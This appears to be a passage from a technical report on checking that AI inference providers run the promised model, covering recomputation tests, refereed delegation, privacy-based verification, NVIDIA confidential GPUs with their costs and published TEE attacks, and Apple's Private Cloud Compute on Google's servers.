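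The provider sends no extra bytes because the answer is the evidence. At a few dollars per million tokens, rerunning 10,000 tokens costs the verifier a few cents. A provider can fool a simpler test, which checks only how probable the returned tokens were, by adjusting the temperature of its quantised model until the average probability looks right. The same adjustment did not fool the test that used a fixed seed.

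For faster detection, *DiFR* also proposes a fingerprint. Provider and verifier multiply the activations by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving distances, and compare the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit storage with a score of 0.999 took 0.31 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.63 for TOPLOC's fingerprint. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on different GPUs, the figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes. TOPLOC's fingerprint could detect quantisation in these tests because a trained classifier replaced its fixed thresholds. Like TOPLOC, the random projection does not show which model generated the text. But to fake the fingerprint, a host still has to run the correct model once over every answer, which reduces what it saves by cheating.

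In November 2025, a small trial tested the method on five public services that sold Llama 3.1 8B. Each answered 2,000 prompts with greedy decoding, which needs no seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their gap. As with Moonshot AI's vendor test, a high score shows that the host runs something different from the reference, but finding the difference takes further investigation.

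A dishonest host could serve the right model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for all others. To check ordinary traffic, the customer needs a host that accepts a seed and discloses exactly how it turns the seed into random numbers. vLLM's code is public, so hosts that run it unmodified already meet the disclosure requirement. *DiFR* did not test speculative decoding. Its proposed extension would require the host to record whether the large model accepted or replaced each draft token.

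### Paying others to check

A customer without the hardware for a large model can pay another party to verify the output by rerunning the computation, but that verifier may skip the work. Most providers are honest most of the time, so a verifier who always reports "correct" without checking will nearly always be right and will save the cost of the computation.

Wang and colleagues designed VeriLLM, a network in which strangers rent out their GPUs, to address this problem. The provider commits to its activations in a Merkle tree, and several verifiers rerun the prefill. A public random procedure then picks positions at which each verifier must reveal its own activations. A verifier that skipped the work has nothing to reveal and loses a deposit. The same machines serve customers and check each other's work, and a machine typically cannot distinguish the two tasks. Security requires only one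 honest verifier, which can escalate a disputed result to a cryptographic proof.

CommitLLM, presented by the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, also combines commitments with later audits for open-weight models. The host keeps its normal GPU software.

### Verde: settling a dispute between two providers

Arun and colleagues have the customer send the same job to two providers and accept the results if they match. If they differ, a referee, which can be the customer's own modest computer, finds out which provider is wrong without running the model. This scheme, called refereed delegation, comes from work by Canetti and colleagues on ordinary programs.

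The procedure needs RepOps or something like it because honest providers must get identical results, down to the last bit. Otherwise, every rounding difference would start a dispute.

1. Each provider sends hashes of its state at several points in the computation. The referee finds the last point at which the hashes agree and the first at which they differ, then asks for more hashes in between until only one step remains. (For a language model, a step can be the computation of one token.)
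2. Within that step, each provider lists every operation in order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ.
3. If the entries name different operations, the referee looks up the correct one in the agreed description of the model. If the inputs differ, it traces them back to the committed weights or to an earlier entry that both providers accepted.
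4. If the inputs agree and the outputs differ, the referee performs that one operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

One honest provider is enough because its record is correct at every step. Any provider with a different final result must depart from that record somewhere, and the referee can see who is wrong at the first departure. The honest provider would therefore win even against nine colluding providers who could outvote it. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee accepts one of their false results, or no dispute begins because their results match. Two hosts could return the same false result without colluding if each decided to save money by running the same 4-bit version of a model.

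The computation costs roughly four times as much as a single ordinary 32-bit run, because two providers do it and each takes about 98% longer for an 8-billion-weight model. Both providers also read the prompt, so the customer gains integrity but exposes the contract to another company. If the two results agree, the customer can use the answer at once. In opML, a related blockchain scheme, a single provider's result becomes final only after a challenge period of about seven days, according to dcolley.

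On 22 April 2026, Gensyn (2026) announced Delphi, a market that depends on reproducible inference. People bet on future events, and an AI model decides who won. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, the model's weights are fixed in advance and anyone can rerun its reasoning with REE.

Sources differ slightly on the date of the move to mainnet, the blockchain where real money changes hands. *Gensyn's Vision*, a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, dates Delphi's mainnet launch to 22 April, and dcolley lists Verde as on mainnet that month. But The Block reported at the launch that Gensyn expected mainnet "in the coming weeks". By late May both Binance and dcolley treated it as live.

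The Block cites Gensyn's figure of "millions" in trades on the test network, which started in December 2025. This figure measures betting volume, not how many model runs anybody has checked or how many disputes Verde has settled, because a market with thousands of trades may need the model only once, to decide the outcome. Gensyn lists REE among its current developer tools, so reproducible reruns are generally available. The evidence for Verde's dispute procedure supports little more than a working prototype with a reported launch.

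### Verification as a by-product of privacy

Rerunning an answer normally requires the verifier to see the prompt. Some cryptographic methods hide the prompt from the provider, and two proposals from 2026 use this secrecy to check the provider's work. Both use secure multi-party computation, in which the customer splits the data into random-looking shares and sends each to a different server. The servers can read the data only if they pool their shares.

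*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides test tokens in the prompt. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions and sets the attention so that they and the real prompt do not affect each other. A trusted party has published the correct logits for many such triples in advance. The servers cannot tell which tokens are the test, so they cannot process only those tokens correctly. In experiments with small Llama and Qwen models, the total difference between computed and published logits was at most 11 when the provider was honest. It was at least 471 after one step of further training and at least 3,499 with 8-bit weights.

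With a 100-token prompt, a cheat has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three positions. But a cheat that leaves out one random token of the prompt escapes detection 97% of the time, and one that leaves out half the tokens escapes about one time in eight.

A second version therefore adds a hidden signal, one of 100 possibilities, to every token of the prompt. A small trained program reads the signal back from the model's final activations with about 99% accuracy. Every token must show the right signal, so if the 99% applied independently to each token, an honest provider would fail 63% of the time on a 100-token prompt. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme sometimes rejects honest work and accepts dishonest work.

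The extra tokens add very little computation, but private inference itself is slow. With SIGMA, an existing two-server system, Llama 2 7B took 22 seconds to produce one token after a 128-token prompt, and about 38 minutes to produce 100. Pal and colleagues compare this with zkLLM, a proof system from 2024 that needed 370 seconds for one token. Newer provers are faster than zkLLM. Solberg's processes a much longer sequence through a larger model in a quarter of the time. Private inference is therefore a poor choice for a customer who only needs integrity, but one who already uses it can add the check with very little extra computation.

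Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, present a private inference protocol that also uses two servers, but runs 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and adds no work for the servers beyond ordinary inference. The customer verifies the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. For Llama 2 70B, the customer needs 179 MB of storage, compared with 140 GB to hold the model. The protocol tolerates cheating by either server, provided the two don't collude. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that whoever prepares the verification data must not collude with the servers either. A platform would therefore have to find two competing hosts and be confident that neither will ever share data with the other.

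Merbaum and colleagues need only one server. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a public weight matrix M by a list of numbers x, and the customer wants to check the server's result y without repeating the multiplication. An error-correcting code spreads even a single wrong entry in y over at least a share δ of the entries in a longer, encoded list. The customer compares t random entries of that list with values derived from x and a table that anyone can compute from M in advance. A wrong result passes one round with probability of at most

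(1 − δ)^t + 1/(q − 1),

where q is the number of values an entry can take, and repeating the round reduces the probability further. If δ were 0.2, for example, checking 100 entries would reduce the first term to about 2 in ten billion. The customer's computer performs the remaining steps itself, including attention. In this way a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights, and a desktop received 24 to 33.

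That speed required a connection of one gigabit per second, a lot of storage for the tables, and a server running an integer version of the model. The server also saw the prompt. Merbaum and colleagues also offer a private mode, but it exchanges messages at every multiplication, so it works better between machines in the same data centre than between two companies over the internet.

### Who holds the weights

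Song's objection to recomputation applies to all of these methods, because the customer of a closed model does not have the weights, the hidden system prompt or the seed. Without the weights, the customer cannot produce the tables or the published logits. Even with the weights, a few words about tacos in an unseen system prompt are enough to make an honest provider's answer fail TOPLOC's test.

A company is better placed to check inference when it owns the model. A developer that rents another company's machines to serve its closed model has the weights, writes the system prompt and can set the seed, so it can check the host with either TOPLOC or *DiFR*. Prime Intellect was in this position with INTELLECT-2. Developers can also use these methods to monitor their own servers. *DiFR* gives the example of a fault at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed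 for weeks.

The developer's customers are still no better off, because they would have to trust the developer's report about itself. An outside auditor could rerun a sample of answers for them, but only if the developer let the auditor load the secret weights and read the customers' prompts.

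## NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode: cost and known attacks

With attested hardware, neither the secret weights nor the customers' prompts have to leave the enclave. For large models, the enclave is typically a server with an Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300.

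### How a confidential server starts

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe the start-up from the manufacturer's side in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from outside the company, partly by instrumenting the H100's driver. The sequence is roughly as follows.

1. The processor creates an encrypted virtual machine. Several virtual machines can share a server under a program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets.
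2. The virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted link. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if somebody is listening. From then on, prompts, weights and answers cross between the two chips only in encrypted form.
3. Both chips measure what they run. The processor keeps a register that it updates for each new component: new value = hash(old value, hash of the component). Nobody can remove or reorder a component without changing the final value. The GPU's measurements fill 64 records, covering such things as its firmware and settings.
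4. Both chips sign a report. The processor's report covers the virtual machine, and the GPU's report covers the GPU.
5. A verifier compares the reports with expected values. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of approved measurements for its firmware and drivers, and runs a service that reports whether it has revoked a certificate. A program inside the virtual machine can check the GPU, or NVIDIA's remote service can check both chips.
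6. If everything matches, the owner of the secrets releases them. These can include the key that decrypts the model's weights. Only now does the GPU accept work. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, a firewall on the chip blocks access from outside, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package. When eight Hopper GPUs work together in confidential mode, they also send unencrypted traffic to each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

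Outsiders can inspect very little of how confidential mode works. Gu and colleagues had only one open-source component to work with, the kernel driver. They found that NVIDIA's patents contradict one of its presentations about which processor on the GPU produces the attestation report. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem in using TEEs for AI governance.

The expected values also vary in how much they reveal. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from the blockchain company Ritual, compares the large cloud providers. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines as a signed binary without the source code, so a customer can confirm that the machine started with the firmware Google intended, but not what that firmware does. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor's measurement covers a Microsoft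 layer underneath the customer's operating system, and that layer reports on the rest. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of a match depends on how recent the list of expected values is.

### Where the weights' fingerprint belongs

None of the GPU measurements that Gu and colleagues describe covers the model. The GPU receives the weights as ordinary data over the encrypted link, so its report is the same for any model. The model's fingerprint therefore has to be added on the CPU side, before the server answers its first prompt.

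Tinfoil includes the fingerprint of the model weights in the start-up settings that the processor measures at launch. Alternatively, measured software could hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to a register that the processor's report includes. Either way, the customer needs the correct fingerprint from somewhere other than the host, and the measured software has to reject weights that don't match it.

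A developer that sends the decryption key only to an approved virtual machine knows which weights the key opens, but the customer knows this only if the weights' fingerprint also appears in a report that the customer can check.

### What the mode costs

The most independent recent measurements come from Anonym, a part of Mozilla. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a server with one H100 from Google and ran two models with confidential mode on and off. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used one to eight B200s in a single server. Their comparisons are the most detailed, but they work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead. NVIDIA tested a larger model on its B300.

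| Hardware | Model | Throughput lost, compared with the mode off | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 4 B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
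| 8 B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server, adapted software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

Wang, Waqas and Smith themselves give 17.7% and 21.1% for the H100 because they divide the loss by the lower figure, measured in confidential mode. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but performance fell by 2% or less in only two of its 14 test settings.

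Latency mostly follows throughput. On the H100, the median Mistral request took 12% to 16% longer in confidential mode at a fixed number of simultaneous requests. The median Qwen request took about 9% longer, except at 32 simultaneous requests, when the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. The confidential server had reached its limit at that load, while the ordinary one still had capacity left. A platform that relies on tests at low load could therefore plan too little capacity, and Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest reserving 15% to 25% more as a starting point.

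In another of their tests, the wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen. These figures are a poor guide to normal service. The Mistral server received ten requests a second but could finish only about 1.5, so requests probably spent most of the wait in the queue.

On the B200 with standard software and 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode made each token take 51% longer and the first token 58% longer. Tinfoil found a similar spread on Blackwell, where the delay between tokens grew by about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode, by about 30% with unadapted software under heavy computation, and by more than 100% with few simultaneous requests. Tinfoil sells confidential inference, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

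### Where the time goes

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid measured no increase in energy use.

The processor controls the GPU by submitting small jobs to it, and each submission now passes through an encrypted channel. On a B200, this raised the cost of a submission from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12. If generating one token for every request in the batch normally takes time T and requires n submissions, the share of throughput lost is

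n × 12 µs / (T + n × 12 µs).

For Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests in the batch, T was 4.5 milliseconds and n was about 185, so the formula predicts a loss of 33%. The measured loss was also about a third. A larger model that took ten times as long per step with the same number of submissions would lose only about 5%, so the loss tends to shrink for large models and large batches. However, larger models also have more layers and need more submissions, so the loss shrinks only if the work per submission grows.

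On the H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral-7B, even though it has 30 billion weights and Mistral-7B has 7 billion. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it may do less work per submission than Mistral-7B, which could explain the larger loss. Wang, Waqas and Smith did not profile the server, so they cannot say which step caused the loss.

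Software can avoid most of the delay that confidential mode adds to job submission by recording a series of GPU jobs and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the processor submitted each job separately, but only 4% longer when it submitted them together.

There is a further delay when the processor reads back each new token. Serving software normally does this while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the copy holds up the scheduler and the GPU has to wait. This wait is the main cause of the 34% to 39% loss in the table. Moving the copy to a separate worker process restores the overlap, but Asad and Grunseid report that standard releases of serving software did not yet include this change.

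Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small transfers take about four times as long. The effect depends on how the host divides the model. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU computes part of each layer, and the GPUs must combine their results before the next layer can start. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the performance loss for MiniMax-M2.7 and still delivered 94% of the throughput.

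The combined losses are largest during prefill. With 1,024 input tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14% of its throughput when it generated 256 tokens, but 1% to 5% when it generated 2,048. Tasks with long inputs and short outputs, such as summarising a long contract, are therefore an unfavourable case. With 32,000 input tokens and 256 output tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% when two GPUs shared the attention computation. Qwen3.5-397B lost only 1.9% on the same task because each GPU handled attention for its own requests.

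Confidential mode also slows loading. Data moved from the processor to the B200 about 15 times more slowly in this mode. A host that keeps one model in GPU memory has this delay only at start-up, but a host that switches between models has it at every switch. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that swapped several models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, which means the mode reduced throughput by 31% to 41%.

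None of these tests covers a model that runs across several servers. Many large services run prefill on one group of GPUs and generate tokens on another, which requires fast transfers between servers. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct route from the network card to the GPU's memory, so the data has to pass through the processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and the network card join the protected area directly, but all the chips involved must support it.

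### Attacks on the processors

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the Intel and AMD processors that confidential servers depend on. In 2026, another group extracted an important AMD secret with software alone.

Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and British universities, broke the protection of AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older TEE for single applications. According to KU Leuven, the attack required limited physical access to the server's motherboard and a device that cost less than 50 euros.

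WireTap and TEE.fail went on to forge attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers obtained attestation keys from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign reports for any software on any computer. They also ran a language model's user interface without any TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a GPU report from a different computer.

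The borrowed GPU report shows that NVIDIA's check depends on the processor's check. The customer relies on software inside the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU report belongs to this server. If the report about the virtual machine is forged, the customer has no other way to confirm that the GPU is connected to that virtual machine.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The attack obtained the secret seed used to derive the key that signs the chip's attestation reports.

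| Attack | What it obtained | Access | Equipment and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers, including Intel SGX attestation keys | Physical | Under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | An Intel SGX attestation key | Physical | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel keys that can forge SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Physical | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes |
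| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | The seed of an AMD Milan chip's attestation key | Software only | No special hardware |

Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD gives the same reason for not planning to mitigate TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors, so servers that use them will remain vulnerable until they are replaced. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

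NVIDIA's white paper, dated August 2025, lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and includes devices that tap the server's main memory. But NVIDIA leaves the protection of that memory to Intel and AMD, which both exclude such attacks from what they protect against. A customer who has read only NVIDIA's white paper would expect more protection than the complete server provides.

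Systems can also fail without any weakness in the chips. For example, the November 2026 breaches at Phala and NEAR AI involved the software around the TEEs.

### When the host is the suspect

Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs for data centres in which the operator guards the hardware. These TEEs work well against hackers, other tenants and administrators who log in remotely. But many customers use a TEE because they do not want to trust the operator. The operator can open its own servers at any time and can easily spare the thousand dollars and 15 minutes needed for a physical attack.

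An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is either. A dishonest host could take the key from one cheap server, process the contract on unprotected machines, and give the customer a report that passes every check. The host could then read the prompt and use any model it liked.

The customer can also be the attacker. NVIDIA promotes a design in which a developer installs its closed model on a customer's own machines and relies on confidential mode to keep the weights secret from the customer. The customer has physical access to the hardware for years, and stolen weights could be worth far more than the equipment needed for an attack.

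One remedy is proof of custody, a signed statement from a known company that it physically controls a particular processor. In its reply to the attacks, Intel says platform owners can demonstrate which machines are theirs. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors known to be in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) propose ways to tie a TEE to an organisation or a data centre.

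The Ritual essay found that Azure's attestation includes a certificate chain showing that the machine belongs to Azure, while Google's attestations for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines had no equivalent. The same firmware could therefore produce an identical-looking report on a server in someone's home. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would let any hosting company sign for its own processors, but the tools for it had not yet been released. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Apple's service on Google's servers has an additional root of trust in Google's Titan chip.

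Proof of custody is most useful when the company that runs the model does not own the data center. If a small provider rents confidential servers from a large cloud company, the provider controls the software but has no physical access to the memory. To cheat, it would need help from the cloud company, which has that access but little to gain from helping. If the cloud company sells the model itself, proof of custody only confirms that the company being checked has physical access to the machine.

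Even a trustworthy custodian can be compelled to cooperate. According to the Ritual essay, US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can forbid the company to tell its customer. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, as rejecting the idea that confidential computing can remove the need to trust the host. She sees its purpose as making forced disclosure of customer data too expensive.

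### The vendors' signing keys

Even if no one attacks a server, the whole system depends on the manufacturers. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's identity, signs its firmware, publishes the list of approved measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. A verifier who follows all the steps confirms that the GPU is in a state NVIDIA approves of. Intel or AMD has the same power over the processor's report. All Intel SGX and TDX attestations depend on one Intel-signed component, which is why a single extracted key was enough to forge both.

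If someone stole a manufacturer's root key, a customer's list of trusted processors would be the only remaining defence. The Ritual essay speculates, without direct evidence, that Intel and AMD also keep the secrets of individual chips, which a government could demand.

An attacker could also forge the signatures by breaking the cryptography behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms and said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Neither NVIDIA's white paper nor Intel's and AMD's replies to the physical attacks include a plan for moving attestation signatures to those standards.

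## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process. In June 2026 Apple began extending it to servers that Google operates, which have Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Those chips offer little protection against a host that opens its own machines, so Apple added further safeguards.

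### From Apple's chips to Google's data centres

Apple introduced the service in June 2024 with Apple Intelligence, its AI features for tasks such as summarising email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built around Apple chips, with the security hardware of an iPhone and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Apple ran the servers in data centres it controlled. It also supplied the chips, the software, the model and the phones that checked the servers, so users had to trust only Apple.

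Apple announced on 8 June 2026, in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, that new workloads would run on Google Cloud. NVIDIA confirms that its Blackwell GPUs serve Apple Foundation Models there in confidential mode. These are Apple's own models, but Apple built the latest generation with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, counts five new models. Some run on the device and others in the cloud.

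Google's servers receive the hardest requests, which involve complex reasoning or using other software as an agent. Apple's announcement doesn't include the name or size of the model that answers them. MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reports on an interview in which Apple executives said that the new Siri doesn't use the Gemini app or the infrastructure that serves Google's own customers.

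Apple has not said outright why it needed another company's machines. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) attributes the move to the new workloads' need for large numbers of AI chips. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), calls it a business dependency. In his view, Apple needed Google's capacity to run models that Google had helped build, and the security design followed from that.

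### One request, from phone to answer

Apple has described the path of a request in detail only for its own servers, though it says its requirements are the same on Google's. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the device's side of the process from the compiled software. Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise the supplier's contract from the earlier example.

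1. The phone chooses between a local model and the cloud. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's features, proofreading ran locally but summarising a text used the cloud. The phone does not tell the user which it has chosen, and it has no setting for local models only.
2. The phone needs permission to use the service. It has already shown an Apple identity service that it is eligible and received a long-lived token, which it exchanged for a batch of single-use tokens. Apple issues both kinds with blind signatures: the phone disguises a token before Apple signs it, then removes the disguise. Apple can later recognise its signature but cannot tell which user received it.
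3. The phone asks for servers. A load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, returns a small set of servers that are likely to be free. It knows which model the request needs but has no information about the user.
4. The phone checks each server's evidence. The server must have a valid certificate for a key held in its hardware. Its attestation must also match a software release in Apple's public transparency log. The phone sends nothing to a server that fails either check.
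5. The phone encrypts the contract and the instruction. It then encrypts the key to this data separately for each server that passed, so the load balancer and other machines along the way cannot read the request.
6. The request travels through a relay run by a third company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the contents. Apple's gateway sees a valid single-use token but not the address.
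7. One server decrypts the request and runs the model. On Apple's own servers, only code that Apple has signed can run, and software loaded at start-up cannot be changed later. Only logs and measurements of a kind that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine.
8. The server returns the summary and deletes the data. It also periodically replaces the memory areas that handled user data, in case a bug left something behind. At every restart, the server discards the random key to its data disk, which makes anything still on the disk unreadable.

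Apple describes three measures against bugs in the inference software on Google's servers. A separate process reads the incoming network data first, which makes it harder for a malformed request to reach the rest of the system. The server replaces shared inference software after a short time. The attested keys stay in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input.

### Apple's five requirements on Google's machines

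Apple's first requirement is stateless computation. A server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep nothing afterwards, even in logs. Nobody except the user may see the data, not even Apple's staff while the server is processing it. On Google's machines, the Intel and NVIDIA protections keep the data from the host during processing, and the inference software is short-lived, which limits the data a bug could cause it to retain. The announcement does not explain how these servers erase their disks.

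The second requirement, enforceable guarantees, means that technical limits must protect the data, rather than a promise. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts traffic and ends up logging thousands of requests while engineers investigate a fault. Apple avoids this by giving the load balancer no decryption keys.

Meeting this requirement is harder on rented machines, because a confidential virtual machine can still leak information to the host through side channels. Apple therefore counts everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as part of the trusted computing base, the components that could break the guarantee. More code then has to be correct, but Apple's rules also apply to that code. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose, so that outsiders can inspect it.

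Apple also allows no privileged runtime access. Cloud engineers can usually get into a running server in an emergency, and so can anyone who steals their credentials. Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of its own servers and applies the same rule to the host system on Google's. Google's engineers can still switch off a machine, disconnect it or open the case.

Non-targetability means that an attacker who controls a few servers cannot direct a particular person's requests to them. The blind signatures and the relay hide who is asking, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. If an attacker controls a share c of the servers and a phone picks s of them at random, the chance that the attacker can decrypt a given request is

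1 − (1 − c)^s.

If 10 of 10,000 servers were compromised and each request were assigned a set of 20 (invented figures), about 2% of requests would have a compromised server in their set, and the attacker could not choose whose requests those were. A dishonest load balancer could raise that share by favouring compromised servers, so Apple designed the selection to be open to statistical auditing.

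This is a good defence against an intruder who attacks one server at a time with cheap equipment. It works less well against the operator, because Google has physical access to every server in its part of the service and the attacker's chances rise quickly with c. Apple argues that an attack on that scale would probably be noticed.

Verifiable transparency requires that independent researchers can examine the software and confirm that the live servers run it. Apple supports this with the transparency log, published binaries and research tools.

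### The hardware ledger and the two roots of trust

Before putting one of its own servers into service, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components, seals the case and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the machine again at the data centre while an observer from outside Apple watches. Apple does not issue the certificate that phones check for until these steps are complete.

Apple's announcement does not mention such inspections at Google's sites. It describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. The ledger resembles the proofs of custody in the previous section, except that the customer, rather than the host, keeps the record.

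A ledger makes it harder to slip a doctored component into the fleet. It could also stop attestation forgeries like those in TEE.fail if the stolen key came from a second-hand processor, because that processor would not be in the ledger. But Apple has not explained whether the phone checks the ledger or Apple checks it when admitting a server. If Apple does it, users have to trust that Apple did the check.

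Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, to back the software attestation of any component that could leak user data. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would therefore still need to defeat a second vendor's attestation.

How much this helps against Google depends on which vendors are involved, and Apple does not list them for each component. Google makes the Titan chip and has the physical access needed to extract a key from an Intel processor. If Intel and Titan were the two roots for some component, Google could in principle defeat both. An attestation that also depended on NVIDIA would be harder for Google to forge.

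Two roots also don't protect against an attacker who reads data directly from the memory of a server running genuine software, because both would correctly report that the software is approved. Against this attack, Apple has to rely on the ledger, the physical security of Google's sites and the difficulty of targeting a particular user.

Converge Digest reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI in June 2026.

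| Level | What the service offers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly policies and promises |
| 1 | An isolated, auditable system with a measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Verifiable transparency, anonymous access and non-targetability |
| 3 | Defences against advanced side channels and supply-chain attacks, with as little trust in the cloud company as possible |

Apple created the scale to describe its own approach, so a high rating is not independent evidence of security. The scale does show which protections Apple thinks ordinary confidential computing lacks.

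### Apple's control of the software

Google cannot replace the service's software without Apple's agreement, because Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple's transparency rules also cover the host's firmware and operating system, so Google seems to need Apple's agreement to update those too, which a cloud company normally does by itself.

Sandhu considers a government making a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. If the government demanded a user's prompts, Google could hand over only encrypted data, because Google does not have the keys. If the government forced Apple to approve software that copied prompts, the software would have to appear in the public log before phones would accept it. It is harder to rule out Google secretly helping with a physical attack, although finding one person's requests would require access to many servers.

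Apple promised in 2024 to publish every production software image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates came out first. Phones can therefore trust a new release for up to three months before outsiders can examine it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced a research environment that runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can inspect releases, modify the software and run demonstration models. Apple also published some of the source code, including the program on the phone that checks attestations. For Google's servers, Apple has promised to publish all binaries and to provide public research tools and access to live servers in a research mode. Access to live servers is important because a simulation on a Mac would leave out the Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

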